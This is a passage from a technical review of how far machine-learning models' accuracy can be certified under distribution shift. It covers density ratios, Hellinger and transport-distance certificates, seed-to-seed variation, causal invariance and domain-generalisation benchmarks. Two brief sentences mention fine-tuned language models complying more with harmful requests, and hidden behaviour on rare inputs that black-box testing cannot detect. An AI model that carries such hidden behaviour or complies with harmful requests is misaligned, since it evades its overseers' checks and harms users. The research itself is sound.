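These results weaken the case for covariate shift, which much of the literature treats as the central assumption. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when the number of possible inputs is very large, the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples. Any labels are then consistent with covariate shift. With photographs, for example, two cameras almost never record exactly the same pixels. Ben-David and Urner add in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of those examples can be unlabelled.

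A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble deployment inputs. The impossibility paper shows how this can increase the error. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The best threshold rule under P assigns 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, with an error of 10%. Deployment inputs all lie above 0.9. Reweighting makes the learner concentrate on the training examples in that range, so it assigns 1 to every deployment input. This cuts the deployment error from 100% to 0 if the labels above 0.9 are unchanged, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they have changed to 0. The learner has the same data in both cases.

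### Networks that differ only in their random seed

These constructions matter more if real training data usually fail to single out one rule, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from P.

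Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early case counts grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so they determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. The early data therefore do not determine the forecast, even though the model is exactly right in both cases.

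For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, which set things like the initial weights and the order of the examples. They trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested both groups on corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

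| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 runs would be about 11 points apart. A run's ImageNet score did not reliably predict its score on corrupted images. But pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 score by about 56 points, so most of the drop was common to all runs.

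Underspecification doesn't account for every failure, because sometimes the best predictor under P has to use a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining such a classifier would probably produce the same fault each time.

The effect also appears in medical systems and in models much simpler than neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their initial weights. The classifiers' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The team also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different variants to represent groups of closely correlated variants. The models did about equally well on British test data, and their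 ranking there only weakly predicted their ranking on people from other backgrounds (the rank correlation was 0.135).

Language models provide a more extreme case. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

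McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a probe set in which shortcuts give wrong answers. One such shortcut is to assume that the second sentence follows from the first if it uses only words from the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. A certificate computed from the MNLI score alone would be almost the same for every run, so to be valid for swaps it would have to allow for the run that got all of them wrong.

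The weights contain information about which rule a run learned. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), runs that did well on word-overlap examples and runs that did badly occupy separate low-error regions of weight space. But this information only identifies the rule a network follows, which we already know in the two-worlds argument.

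Recent experiments reproduce the shape and colour example almost exactly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. From "The dog has barked", a model could learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. The rules differ on "The dog that can swim has barked", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim has barked?" The study trained models with 80 seeds for each of several mixtures of training data. With some mixtures, scores on sentences that separate the rules clustered near 0% and 100%. When 90% of the training data favoured the correct rule, three-layer models all scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

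Larger models also vary between runs, though the published differences are smaller. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times on each dataset and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful on average. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that results varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest, because those error bars reflect only the choice of test questions.

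### Does training favour the right rule?

Training does not pick a surviving rule at random, because the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data all make some rules easier to learn than others. These preferences are called inductive biases, and they often suit real problems. BiT did better than ResNet-50 on every test above, by 26 points on ObjectNet. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size, and found that training went much the same way each time, apart from some outlier runs. Inductive bias is probably a large part of why networks often work on new kinds of data. This is consistent with the two-worlds argument, which concerns what we can prove about a network and not how often networks succeed.

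But inductive bias cannot fill the gap in the proof. Even with a complete theory of training, we could prove only that the network will follow shape. We would still need to know that the correct labels follow shape, which is a fact about the world. Under a shift, a certificate that relies on a mistaken bias is false, whereas a badly chosen prior only loosens a PAC-Bayes bound for P.

The BERT runs show that consistency between seeds is not enough either. None of the 100 runs scored above 4% on another type of HANS pair, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Someone who retrained the model many times would have seen a very stable but wrong inductive bias. McCoy and colleagues suggest two remedies, stronger inductive biases and training sets that cover more kinds of sentence. The additional sentences would help a certificate more directly,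 because their labels rule out some of the competing rules.

A track record could support a claim about inductive bias. Suppose a training method has coped with all 100 earlier changes of data. If the next change is an independent draw from the same source as those 100, the rule of three puts the chance of failure below about 3%. This is a held-out test in which each change of distribution counts as one example. It needs labelled data from all 100 changes, which few applications have, and it assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones. Ordinary testing has a further weakness if we do not trust whoever trained the network. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, no feasible amount of black-box testing can rule out hidden behaviour on rare inputs.

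Nobody can yet state the inductive biases of large networks precisely enough to use them as a premise. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, says that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere, and that inductive biases determine which one a model learns. It lists as research questions how design choices shape those biases and how the biases affect behaviour on new data. The premise that training usually finds sensible rules does not specify which rules count as sensible or on which inputs, so it does not exclude any particular rule. To exclude one, a premise has to relate Q to P explicitly, for instance by limiting how far the data can change or by naming the features on which the correct answer depends.

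## What can be guaranteed if the change in the data is limited in size?

The simplest premise that relates Q to P is a limit on how much they differ. How useful the limit is depends on how we measure the difference and whether anyone can show that the real deployment data stay within it.

### When no input becomes much more common

Assume covariate shift. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the number of times more likely the input x is under Q than under P. Weighting each loss by this ratio turns an average over P into an average over Q:

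R_Q(f) = E_P[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)].

If w(x) is never larger than B, it follows that

R_Q(f) ≤ B · R_P(f).

With an error of 1% under P and B = 20, the error under Q is at most 20%.

The error can get that high. Suppose 2% of the training photographs and 40% of the deployment photographs show night scenes, and nothing else changes. Night scenes become 20 times as common, so B is 20. A network that gets half of the night scenes wrong and makes no mistakes on the rest has an error of 1% under P and 20% under Q. To certify an error of at most 5% under Q, we would need to show that the error under P is at most 0.25%. By the rule of three, that takes about 1,200 test examples from P with no errors.

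In this example we can estimate B by counting night scenes in unlabelled samples from P and Q, but only because we assumed that night scenes are alike in both. In general, no finite sample can bound the largest ratio, because the sample from P may miss a rare kind of input. We can still bound R_Q(f) under a weaker condition. If the ratio exceeds B only on inputs that make up a share η of Q, then R_Q(f) ≤ B · R_P(f) + η.

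A limit on the ratio is also a stronger assumption than it looks. If a normally distributed feature with standard deviation 1 moves from mean 0 to mean 1, the ratio is exp(x − 1/2), which is about 12 at x = 3 and 90 at x = 5, so no B is large enough for every x. Researchers in causal inference use a related condition, strict overlap, which limits the ratio from below as well as above. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that two normal distributions of one variable satisfy it only if they are identical. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), when there are many variables, strict overlap forces the difference between the two groups' means, averaged across the variables, to be close to zero. The ratios of independent features also multiply, so if an input has 100 such features, each with a ratio of up to 1.1,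 the ratio for the whole input can reach about 13,800.

### Importance weighting

The formula for R_Q(f) also gives an estimate, which is often more useful than the worst case. The estimate is the average loss on labelled test examples from P, with each loss multiplied by w(x). This is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In the photograph example, the loss on each night scene is multiplied by 20 and the loss on each day scene by about 0.61, and the estimate is correct on average without any labels from Q.

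The price is a smaller effective sample size, usually calculated as

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

A test set of 10,000 photographs with about 200 night scenes has an effective size of about 1,200. Larger shifts reduce the effective size far more. If ten independent normal features each move by half a standard deviation, 10,000 examples have an effective size of about 820. If each moves by a full standard deviation, the effective size is less than one. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) connects this loss to generalisation bounds through the Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes how, in practice, a few examples with huge weights dominate the average.

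In practice people also have to estimate the ratio, while much of the theory assumes it is bounded or known exactly. Errors in the estimated weights carry over into the estimated risk.

Importance weighting cannot help with inputs that P never produces, because there are no examples to give more weight to. In the earlier example with round and square objects, mixed objects make up half of Q and none of P. Every training object gets a weight of 1/2, and the weighted error of the network that follows shape is 0 in both worlds, although its true error in the colour world is 50%. The weights average 1/2 instead of 1, which shows that half of Q is missing from the calculation. Counting that half as possible errors gives the correct certificate of 50%. A common variant rescales the weights to average 1, which hides the missing half.

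Reweighting by the density ratio of the inputs does not help if the inputs stay the same and only their correct answers change, because the ratio is then 1 everywhere. It can help when the mixture of inputs changes, though coverage may fall. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. In one test, the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, and the precision of a policy tuned on the old mixture fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting brought precision back to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%.

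### A ball of distributions around P

A distributionally robust bound limits the largest R_Q(f) over all distributions Q within some distance ρ of P. These distributions form a "ball" with radius ρ. The simplest distance is the total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The network is wrong" is such an event, so

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + TV(P, Q).

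The total variation bound holds even if the correct answers change. For the night scenes, the total variation is 0.38, so the bound is 39%, compared with 20% from the density ratio. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same inequality for a detector of AI-written text. It notes that a numerical certificate needs a justified upper limit on the total variation, and that a small deployment sample alone can't provide one if the documents can be of any kind.

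Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, defined by

H(P, Q)² = 1 − ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) dz,

where z stands for an input and its answer together. H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a network with error e under P, the certified limit at radius ρ is

e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)·√((2 − ρ²)·e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e),

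provided that ρ² is at most 1 − √e.

For error rates, this formula follows from simple geometry. An error rate e can be represented by an arrow with coordinates √e and √(1 − e), which always has length 1. The integral in the definition of H is at most the cosine of the angle between the arrows for P and Q, so a limit on H also limits this angle. The arrow for the worst Q is at the largest allowed angle from the arrow for P, in the direction of more errors. The table gives the result for a network with 1% error and, for comparison, an example of a shift of each size.

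| Hellinger radius | Certified error | Shift of one normal feature with this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 0.28 standard deviations |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.57 standard deviations |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.87 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 54% | 1.52 standard deviations |

The calculation needs only the average and variance of a bounded loss under P, so it doesn't require access to the network's internals. Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for large image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for language models on two text datasets.

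They then compared certified with measured error, first by drawing 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and of Yelp reviews. The measured errors never exceeded the certified ones, but were clearly lower. A calculation shows how large such a gap can be. If one of ten equally common classes disappears, H is about 0.23, and a network with 5% error gets a certificate of 27%, although its error on the other nine classes can average at most 5.6%. Weber and colleagues say the gap arises partly because random changes rarely hit the worst case, and partly because the certificate also covers many other kinds of shift in the same ball.

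The second comparison used handwritten digits coloured green for 0–4 and red for 5–9 in training, with the colours swapped at deployment. The network learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues mixed digits in the original and swapped colours in different proportions and found the certificates quite tight. If a network is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, its error on a mixture with 10% swapped digits is 10%. H is again about 0.23 for this mixture, and the formula also gives exactly 10%. A certificate from the formula is therefore loose only when the real shift is milder than the worst one in the ball.

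The size of H is much harder to determine. Weber and colleagues write that estimating it from data is largely an open problem, and note that any continuous distribution is at distance 1 from a finite sample. H can also be close to 1 for a change that people would hardly notice. If the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image were independent normal variables and the mean of each shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, H would be 0.99, and the certificate for a network with 1% error would be vacuous.

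### How far the inputs have to move

The Wasserstein or transport distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance we must move inputs to turn P into Q, so P and Q remain close even when every image changes slightly. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) use it in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* to certify image classifiers against changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. They measure the distance between two images by the size of the adjustment that turns one into the other, and each image keeps its label when adjusted.

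Their method applies a random adjustment to every image before the network sees it. If two images differ by an adjustment of size d, their randomised versions have nearly the same distribution, with a total variation of at most ψ(d). The network's chances of being right on the two images therefore differ by at most ψ(d). The function ψ is concave, which means that it flattens out as d grows, so the average of ψ(d) is at most ψ of the average distance. This gives

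accuracy under Q ≥ accuracy under P − ψ(ρ).

For brightness and saturation, the random adjustment is uniform between 0 and some number a, and ψ(ρ) is ρ/a, capped at 1. With a = 12, one of the settings in the experiments, an average shift of 1.2 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. For colour, the adjustment is normal with standard deviation σ, and ψ(ρ) = erf(ρ/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. With σ = 10, an average shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Doubling the red channel before the image is rescaled is a shift of this size.

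For hue shifts, Kumar and colleagues rotate the colours by a random angle anywhere on the colour circle. An image and its hue-shifted copy then produce the same distribution of inputs to the network, so ψ is 0. On CIFAR-10 the certified accuracy was 87.9% for any amount of hue shift. For colour shifts, a similar method that gives the network only one randomly chosen colour channel reached 87.1%. These figures hold at 99.9% confidence and took about 25 seconds to compute from 100,000 samples.

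They also measured the accuracy of ordinary networks under random shifts of the same kinds. For small shifts, the certified accuracy of the randomised network was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without such adjustments. It was reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with them, and almost equal to it for hue. These are the best results of the three approaches, but they cover a narrow set of changes. The distance between two images is infinite unless one is an adjusted version of the other, so no radius covers a new camera that also blurs its pictures. The adjustments must also leave the correct label unchanged, which they do for frogs and trucks but not for ripe and unripe tomatoes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances like these may not suit changes in weather, user preferences or facial expressions.

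For more general distances, such as that between pixel values, the usual tool is a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L as an input moves and keeps its label, then R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρL. The 0/1 loss jumps between 0 and 1, so the bound needs a smoother loss that is never smaller than it. Neural network verifiers can compute valid upper limits on L, but these may be very large. If each of ten layers can double a distance, multiplying these factors gives a limit of 1,024 for the network, and the average shift ρ must then be below about 0.0001 to add no more than 10 percentage points to the bound.

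Chu (2026) writes in *Concave Certificates* that such global bounds are often conservative. The common alternative uses the gradient of the loss at the data points, but Chu points out that this is only an approximation for very small radii, not a true upper bound. *TRACE* (2026) replaces both unknown quantities with estimates, using a high quantile of the gradient sizes in place of L. These estimates may be good enough for diagnosing a problem, but they don't give a sound bound.

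### A bound that leaves out the correct answers

It is easy to overlook the condition that each input keeps its label. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, a paper from February 2026, set out to bound the shifted risk using only quantities that people can check. They assume covariate shift and a transport distance of at most ρ between the inputs of P and Q. If L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as the prediction changes, and L_f is that of the network, their Lemma 3.8 states that

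R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρ · L_ℓ · L_f.

A network that always outputs 0 is a counterexample to the lemma. Suppose the only inputs are 0.49, with correct answer 0, and 0.51, with correct answer 1, and the loss is the absolute difference between the output and the correct answer. Under P, 99.9% of inputs are 0.49 and the rest are 0.51. Under Q, every input is 0.51. Each input has the same correct answer in both distributions, so covariate shift holds. The distance ρ is about 0.02, L_ℓ is 1, and L_f is 0 because the output never changes. The lemma therefore limits the risk under Q to 0.1%, but the true risk is 100%. The density ratio gives the correct risk, since the input 0.51 becomes 1,000 times as common and 1,000 × 0.1% is 100%.

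The mistake is in the first line of the proof. Let g(x) be the expected loss at input x over the correct answers that occur at x. To compare g(x) with g(x′), the proof changes the network's input from x to x′ but still averages over the answers at x. It therefore leaves out how much the correct answer changes and includes only the change in the prediction.

To repair the lemma, we need a limit on how fast the correct answers can change. Suppose the total variation between the answer distributions at any two inputs is at most K times the distance between the inputs. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

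R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ρ · (L_ℓ · L_f + K).

In the counterexample, the answer changes completely over a distance of 0.02, so K is 50. The added term is 99.9 points, and the bound is correctly 100%. A theorem in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) includes a condition of this kind, using the Lipschitz constants of both the model and the true function. Kumar and colleagues need no K because in their definition a shift can't change an image's label. The one-dimensional worked example of Gokavarapu and colleagues likewise carries the training labels along with the inputs.

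Gokavarapu and colleagues discuss a constant classifier whose risk jumps from 0 to 100% after a small shift, but the correct answer changes for every input, which violates the covariate shift assumption. They conclude that a bound needs covariate shift and a certified limit on the network's sensitivity. The example with two inputs satisfies both conditions, and the bound still fails. Their later bound for additive models (sums of functions of single features) relies on the same lemma and has the same gap.

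Analysing the network cannot give K, because K describes the task. K is infinite if correct answers switch abruptly at a boundary, but finite if there is a gap between the classes. For example, if inputs with different answers are always at least 5 units apart, K is 1/5, and an average shift of 0.5 adds at most 10 percentage points to the network's own term. Someone would have to justify assuming that gap for inputs that the training data may not contain.

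### Who chooses the radius?

Gokavarapu and colleagues allow the radius ρ to be prescribed by a designer or derived from data as an upper confidence limit. If ρ is prescribed, the certificate is conditional. It gives the risk if the shift is no larger than ρ, but does not establish that the shift is within that limit.

Deriving the limit from data works well for a few variables but poorly for images. According to Chu, the radius needed to cover sampling error alone shrinks at the rate N^(−1/n), where N is the number of examples and n is the number of dimensions. Halving the radius therefore takes twice as much data in one dimension but about 1,000 times as much in ten, and an image has thousands of dimensions. Real photographs fill only a small part of that space, so the true rate may be faster, but a certificate that uses a faster rate needs a further assumption.

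Another option is to choose the radius by testing candidates. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures how often the limit from each candidate radius covers the average loss on fixed batches of data. The paper distinguishes this from covering the true average loss and from having the true distribution inside the ball. In its synthetic purchasing problem, demand lies between 0 and 1, and each unit of shortage costs 20 times as much as a unit bought in advance. At radius 1, the ball contains every possible distribution of demand, so the limit always covers the loss from buying the maximum.

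A radius that is too small or too large can hurt performance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares the distributionally robust approach with one that sets a target instead of a radius. The target-based approach can do better when the chosen radius is well below the true shift. Once the radius exceeds the true shift, the ball contains the real distribution and the robust approach does better. If the radius grows much further, however, the penalty for the worst case in the ball becomes dominant.

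Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, provide the clearest evidence on whether natural shifts fit within a useful radius. They trained image classifiers on several sources, such as different styles of picture, and tested them on sources absent from training. They measured transport distances between the representations in the network's last hidden layer, again with fixed labels. The worst case within radius ρ comes from moving examples to the nearest point that the network gets wrong, starting with those closest to an error, until the squared distance moved, averaged over all examples, reaches ρ². If half the examples are 1 unit from an error and half are 3 units away, a radius of 1 allows all of the first half and about one in nine of the second to be moved, which makes the worst-case error about 56%.

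To make different networks comparable, Mehra and colleagues then scaled distance so that 1 is the distance to the nearest distribution on which the network gets everything wrong. At any radius of 1 or more, the only valid certificate is therefore an accuracy of 0%. Yet at a distance of 1.2, one of their classifiers had a measured accuracy of 75% to 90%, depending on the test source. A smaller radius would give a better certificate, but it would no longer cover these sources. Training on the worst cases narrowed the gap between certified and measured loss but slightly lowered accuracy on the original sources.

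Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) similarly write in *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this approach gives non-trivial guarantees only for small balls, while shifts in real data are generally large. The hue certificate avoids this problem because it holds at every radius, but it does so by making the network ignore hue, which is right only when hue is irrelevant to the task.

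## When does a stable rule or structure carry over to inputs never seen?

If the correct answers follow the same rule for all inputs, and the network follows that rule too, it does not matter how far Q is from P. The hue certificate is one instance of this. It is hard to find such a rule in the training data and to justify the belief that it will still hold at deployment.

### Predicting from causes and from effects

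Suppose a clinic predicts the severity of an illness, y, from two features. The first, x₁, is exposure to a toxin that causes the illness. It has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x₁ plus noise of variance 1. The second, x₂, is a blood marker that is an effect of the illness and equals y plus noise of variance 0.1. With plenty of data, least squares gives the prediction x₁/11 + 10x₂/11, which has a mean squared error of about 0.09. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁, which has an error of 1.0. Any held-out test on data from P would favour the model with both features.

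Now suppose the clinic switches to a marker that falls as the illness gets worse, so that x₂ is −y plus the same noise. The two-feature model is then off by

(20/11)·x₁ + (21/11)·(noise in y) − (10/11)·(noise in x₂),

and its mean squared error is (400 + 441 + 10)/121, or about 7.0. Predicting 0 for every patient would give an error of only 2.0. The error of the model that uses x₁ alone stays at 1.0, whatever happens to the marker and however much the exposures change, as long as y is still x₁ plus noise of variance 1.

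Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this property to identify causes. If nothing interferes with y itself, the distribution of y given all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change. They therefore compare several environments, which are datasets of the same variables collected under different conditions. In the example, suppose there is a second environment where x₁ has variance 4 and the noise in x₂ has variance 1.

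| Features used | Best prediction, environment 1 | Best prediction, environment 2 | Error in 1 | Error in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| x₂ | 0.95x₂ | 0.83x₂ | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂ | 0.50x₁ + 0.50x₂ | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Only x₁ gives the same rule and the same error in both environments. Peters and colleagues' procedure tests every set of features for this stability and keeps the features that appear in every set that passes. If the test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with at least 95% probability, and whenever it passes, every feature kept is a cause. If the environments are identical, all four sets in the table pass. One of them is empty, so the procedure keeps no features, which is safer for a certificate than keeping one that isn't a cause.

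The guarantee assumes that y depends on its causes in the same way in all the training environments and at deployment. The main version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the features and y. Data from the training environments can refute the first assumption for those environments but cannot confirm it for a new one. If y became −x₁ plus noise at deployment, the x₁ model's error would be 5.0, and by the two-worlds argument the earlier data could not have ruled this out.

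The premise about the learner is that the model uses only the causes and has the right form. For a linear model, one can check the first part by reading the weight on x₂. Having the right form matters just as much. The line fitted to y = x² in the earlier example used only x, the sole cause, and the rule never changed, but the line still failed at x = 3.

### Learning stable features from several environments

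Testing every set of features takes about a million tests for 20 features, and it makes little sense for images, since single pixels do not cause labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to let a network compute its own features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the practical version, training minimises

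Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Φ is the network's output, R_e is its risk in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no environment would benefit from scaling the output up or down. In the clinic example, the two-feature rule from environment 1 has no penalty there, but in environment 2 its error would fall if we multiplied its output by about 0.87. Among linear predictions, only x₁ and the constant 0 have no penalty in either environment, and the constant loses because of its higher risk.

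Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured handwritten digits, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training on the pooled data reached 87.4% accuracy in training but 17.1% on the test, because the network relied on colour. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test.

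They also proved that when the relations are linear, invariance across sufficiently many and varied training environments extends to all environments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear networks.

### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which the label is +1 or −1, some features have a stable relation to the label, and others have a relation that differs between environments. In the linear case, with unlimited data, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) recovers the stable rule if there are more training environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, its best solution uses unstable features.

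For example, suppose every feature has variance 1 given the label, and the stable feature has mean 1 when the label is +1. Two unstable features have means 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second. All the means change sign when the label is −1. Neither unstable feature has a fixed relation to the label, but their sum has mean 4 in both environments. A classifier that combines this sum with the stable feature is optimal in both environments and has an error rate of about 0.13%, compared with 16% for the stable feature alone, so IRM selects it. If the unstable features' means are −3 and −1 at deployment, this classifier is wrong 99% of the time. A suitable third environment would have exposed the problem, but with 100 unstable features it would take 101 environments.

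In the non-linear case, even many training environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that follows the stable rule close to the training data and the ordinary, colour-like rule everywhere else. With 100 unstable features, it can depart from the stable rule on fewer than four training examples in a million, so its penalty is almost zero. In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, it follows the ordinary rule on nearly every input. If the unstable features' relation to the label is also strongly reversed there, it misclassifies almost every input.

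The construction proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Even so, a certificate based on a small IRM penalty would have to hold for this predictor too. Rosenfeld and colleagues concede that the problem would be solved if the training environments roughly covered all possible environments, but they point out that ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well.

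### Do these methods beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and gave every method the same search over settings, training 45,900 networks in total. When they chose the settings using held-out images from the training domains, average accuracy on the hidden domains was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point, whichever way they chose the settings.

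On the coloured digits, one of the seven datasets, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the hidden domains, when settings were chosen on the training domains. When settings were chosen on labelled data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM's clear advantage therefore depended on labels from Q, which a method for unseen domains is not supposed to need. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that every such method assumes its own kind of invariance, and that these assumptions cannot be tested.

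*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested whether models do better when they are given the causes instead of relying on a method to find them. It covered 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, and used existing research to select the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these were four of the 25 features: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes, both in the original domain and in the new one. Even adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes, improved accuracy in new domains.

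The clinic example shows how this can happen even when the theory is correct. Suppose the marker keeps its direction but gets noisier. If its noise variance rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the two-feature model's error rises to 0.42, still less than half the x₁ model's error of 1.0. The x₁ model is better only if the noise variance exceeds 1.2, twelve times its original value. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, causal features did better only after a strong shift. Their study measures accuracy under shifts that did occur, whereas the causal guarantee also covers shifts that have not happened yet. A user who wants a certificate may reasonably accept the x₁ model's larger error to get a limit that holds when the marker reverses.

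Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give another explanation in *When Shifts Happen*. If a hidden variable influences both the features and the outcome, and its distribution changes, the premise of Peters and colleagues fails. Features that are neither causes nor effects of the outcome can then help predict it, because they carry information about the hidden variable. In one of their experiments, an ordinary network was 80.9% accurate in new domains, compared with 65.5% for IRM.

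More recent work has questioned the benchmarks themselves. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) observe that on most popular benchmarks, networks that do better on P also do better on Q. They show that this pattern should not be strong if the shift makes networks that rely on unstable features less accurate, so most of these benchmarks cannot show whether removing such features helps. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) finds that averaging over very different test examples can produce this pattern and hides the groups on which networks fail. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) add that when models are trained on web data, the training data may already contain the "unseen" domain.

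The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed than the 2020 comparison. *ODP-Bench* (2025) still states that no algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine sources such as video and sound, and describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal. That description fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but fits less well for motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. No method was best everywhere. A network trained on the target domain itself diagnosed 99.9% of the motor faults correctly.

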